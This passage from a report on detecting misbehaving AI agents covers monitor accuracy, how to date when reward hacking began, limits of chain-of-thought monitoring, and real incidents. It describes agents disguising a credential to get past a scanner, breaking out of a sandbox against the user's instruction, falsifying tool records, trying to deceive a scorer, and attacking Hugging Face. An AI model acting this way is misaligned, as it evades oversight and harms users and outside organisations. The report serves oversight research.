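| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.91 | 0.91 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.97 | 0.93 | 86% | 58% |

The examples improved the AUROC of the two weaker monitors but made the strongest one clearly worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the strongest monitor already detected these patterns and that the examples made it focus less on others. An overseer who adds examples to a prompt should therefore measure their effect on each monitor, since examples that help one model may not help another.

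### Dating the onset of reward hacking

Comparisons across time matter even more when the overseer wants to know when an agent began to misbehave. Wang and colleagues tested detectors on six of their training runs with a planted judge bias, for which they already had reference onsets. The detectors received the prompts, answers, scoring rules and, in most cases, the visible scores, but not the part of each score that came from the planted bias.

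Wang and colleagues compared two fixed monitors, which judge each training step separately, with an AI agent that could open different parts of the training log, run calculations, and test its own hypotheses. One of the monitors was also given the visible score. The agent compared early answers with late ones, identified what had changed, and narrowed down the step at which the change began.

| Training data and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with score |
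|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, certain format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Health questions, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed | missed |
| Health questions, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed | missed |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed | missed |

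The fixed monitors missed all three runs on health questions. In the other three runs, the monitor without the score was off by an average of 72 training steps and the one with the score by 100, so seeing the score didn't help. An answer that praises itself may look normal on its own, and its score is high whether or not the agent earned it. An overseer can spot the pattern by comparing answers across training, because later ones contain such praise much more often than earlier ones.

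The agent found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where its estimate was still within the reference range. General-purpose coding agents built on four language models also found hacking in all six runs, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. The ability to compare steps therefore seems to matter more than the details of Wang and colleagues' agent, although it was more accurate.

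All six runs in this test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would report an onset in an honest run. Each run also had only one planted bias, and the trained model was small. In a real training run, several shortcuts could appear at different times and make the onset harder to date.

### Why more information can hurt a real monitor

By the data processing inequality, an ideal monitor never loses from receiving a richer record. Yet real monitors did better with extracts than with full transcripts, and GPT-5.4-mini did worse with six added examples. The results are compatible because a real monitor falls short of the ideal one's ceiling, and extra text can widen the shortfall by more than it raises the ceiling:

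change in real performance = change in ceiling − change in shortfall

For example, suppose that seeing an agent's reasoning raises the highest possible detection rate from 90% to 96%. If the monitor then falls 14 percentage points short of that maximum instead of 5, because it has to read much more text, its actual detection rate drops from 85% to 82%.

Extract-and-evaluate clearly reduces the shortfall. The extracts contain no information about the agent beyond what is in the full transcript, so they can't raise the ceiling. The whole gain of 16.8 points must therefore come from the monitor making better use of what it reads.

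Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study the ceiling and the shortfall for monitors that read only the prompt and the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the property the monitor looks for in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. They prove that reading the reasoning raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by an amount δ that satisfies

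0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y to someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0.005, for example, reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

For a real monitor, the gap to the ideal accuracy is at most

√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how poorly the monitor predicts the agent's output from its reasoning. The elicitation error measures how poorly the monitor would recognise misbehaviour even if it saw the output. If the two are 0.005 and 0.015, the monitor's accuracy is at most 20 points below the ideal. A monitor that uses the agent's own model to predict the output has no information gap but can still have an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current language models. The confusion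 over side tasks is consistent with elicitation error, since the monitor saw the relevant text and misjudged it.

Their model also makes the benefits of reasoning more surprising. They assume that the property being detected depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that sees both gains nothing from the reasoning. For example, whether a program cheats its tests depends on the program itself. But when Bercovich and colleagues removed the reworded reasoning and kept the actions, the detection rate fell from 62% to 44%. This is probably because a sentence about a plan is easier to understand than the long series of commands that carries it out. Anwar and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyse it. Sandbagging depends on intent, so reasoning might give even an ideal monitor more evidence of it.

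The ceiling on a monitor's accuracy can also change while the monitor stays the same. Anwar and colleagues trained language models on programming, mathematics and translating mathematical statements into a formal language. On the mathematics and translation tasks, the accuracy of a monitor that read the reasoning fell sharply during training, even though the monitor had no influence on the reward. Their estimate of how much the reasoning reveals about the output also fell. In such a case, a better monitor of the same reasoning might not restore the lost accuracy, and the overseer would do better to look at the outputs too.

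*BenchShield* (2026) concludes that a full trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information to detect hacking reliably. Its labels also draw on the grader's code, the record of the outcome and the configuration of the environment. A language model that saw only the task, the trajectory and the outcome was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacking trajectories and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

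But a monitor with no useful evidence should be right about half the time on an even mix of cases. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably 40 hacking and 40 honest trajectories, and random guessing would score this low on such a sample only about 1% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have made 64% of them right. The model was therefore probably detecting real differences between the trajectories but interpreting them backwards, and the grader's code might have helped it correct this.

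## Evidence from real training runs and incidents

In most controlled experiments, researchers know which agents misbehaved before they test a monitor, but in real training runs and incidents, someone first has to notice that something is wrong. The first sign is often easy to observe, such as an odd score or a security alert, but finding out what happened usually requires reading trajectories.

### How METR found the cases in MALT

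In October 2025, METR published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. To find reward hacking, its staff looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and had a language model classify some of the transcripts. A person then read each suspected case and made the final decision before it entered the dataset. METR doesn't report how many cases each method found first.

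| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted misbehaviour and other notable behaviour | 171 | yes |
| Misbehaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | yes |
| Benign | 1,014 | yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | no |

METR expects about 6% of the labels in the last group to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, almost three times the number of unprompted cases it confirmed.

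If a reader sees only the transcripts that a quick filter flags, even a perfect reader can't find the bad runs the filter missed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs are bad, and the filter flags 60% of the bad runs and 2% of the honest ones. The reader then has only 316 transcripts to read. If the reader recognises 95% of the bad runs among them, the filter and reader together catch 114 of the 200, or 57%. A test of the reader on flagged transcripts alone would still give a detection rate of 95%.

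The other 80 bad runs are among 9,684 transcripts that nobody reads. Reading 300 of them at random would give a 92% chance of finding at least one bad run. Comparing two filters also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If a score check finds 50 hacks, a keyword search finds 60, and 30 are on both lists, the score check has caught half of the keyword search's cases. If it also caught half of all hacks, there are about 100 in total, and 20 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because blatant hacks are easier for both filters to find.

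METR's filters would tend to miss a hack that earns an ordinary score and uses none of the keywords. Sandbagging is even harder to find this way, because a deliberately low score looks like a lack of ability. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found no clear cases. The agent gave up early in 32 runs, but it could have had innocent reasons for doing so. Most of the sandbagging examples in MALT therefore come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet following instructions to underperform. METR warns that the number of cases in the dataset is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is.

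The best language-model monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging on the reviewed transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about what METR's staff could follow up during an evaluation, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made sandbagging harder to detect but had little effect on the detection of reward hacking, though few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

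The monitors also missed some obvious cases that METR found by other methods. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, output a suspicion score of 0 and a statement that the agent had not tampered with timers. An implausibly fast result might have been a better warning than the monitor's assessment of the transcript.

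### Three estimates from the same runs

Scores can also mislead the people who run the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended mostly on how it treated those attempts:

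| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure could understate the model's ability, because the model might also be able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Undetected cheating would count as success under all three methods, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

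METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge the model's abilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR doesn't explain how it detected the cheating, so we can't tell which signal came first. In the two examples it gives, the model exposed a hidden set of tests and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The agent's actions probably confirmed the cheating in such cases, since a pass obtained this way gets the same score as any other.

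### Actions that look acceptable one at a time

Many safeguards for AI agents check each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how these checks fell short for an internal model that could work on one problem for days.

In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner detected a login credential in its first attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI argues that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

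In another case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then made the public submission. A monitor that sees only the last action can't judge whether the submission was misconduct, because that depends on what the user said earlier.

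OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI says limited, monitored use exposed the original problems, but it doesn't identify the signal that first revealed either case.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it could run. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, the test shows little about unfamiliar misbehaviour.

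### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

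The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, as well as forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use message boards |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue |
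| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service overloaded by agents | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began to investigate |
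| 20 July | Login credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the breach | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, 23 days after the first security alert, and about eight weeks after a team saw the message board.

The alerts came from network scanning, a service failure and account activity, not from a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. The alert on 19 July came from other agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems rather than from the attack on Hugging Face. The matching credentials, along with an OpenAI server name and an outside account that both companies had found in their investigations, then showed who was responsible.

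Axios concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The alert of 27 June supports this. Staff identified both the evaluation and the message board but let the run continue, though the alert would count as a success in a detection rate.

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI developed that system with knowledge of the incident and gives no false-alarm rate for it. Its monitoring in July concentrated on staff using coding agents rather than on research runs such as ExploitGym.

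OpenAI also tested a reviewer, available to its customers, that checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Checks on single actions might therefore have been enough to raise an alarm in this incident, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to the evaluation.

### What the training records showed afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

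In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data that the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have shown almost no change. OpenAI could separate the serious cases because it had the content of the trajectories and knew after the incident what to look for.

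The scores in ExploitGym could have exposed cheating, because some of its tasks appear to be impossible and a pass on one of them would have been suspicious. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. According to METR, they could have submitted these answers for full marks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it.

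### What the agents' messages and reasoning showed about motive

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to find or steal solutions.

METR's investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to make a false solution pass. METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating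 and were inclined to help their peers.

An agent might download the same file either to find answers or to understand the scorer. METR's conclusion therefore depends on the agents' stated reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

It also depends on the AI agents that did much of METR's analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them.

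At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained tool calls that an agent had falsified, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI's report states that no observed attempt to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them.

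A full trajectory is the richest record only if the agent can't change it. In this case the agents tried to falsify their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators.

### Misbehaviour that no one noticed

METR had to check whether the set of transcripts it had was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for the message board's name. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check works because the board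 is a separate record of what the agents did, but the check can't find agents that misbehaved without using the board.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed, so this figure can't be used to calculate how often they happen.

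The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because conspicuous misbehaviour is easier to notice. Suppose 90 agents misbehave conspicuously and people notice half of them, while 900 misbehave quietly and people notice 1%. Conspicuous misbehaviour would then make up 45 of the 54 reported cases (83%) but 90 of the 990 actual cases (9%). The agents in the Hugging Face incident overloaded a service, scanned a network and broke into another company. An agent that quietly copied an answer during training would not have triggered the alerts that those actions did.

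A fall in reported misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. On the same day, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to an OpenAI service. OpenAI discovered this nine days later, after the service had failed.

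METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule out that a model has learned to evade detection, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

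OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, including during training. Its staff would then rely less on outages and network alerts to decide which runs to investigate, but they would still need to read some unflagged runs to learn what the monitor misses.
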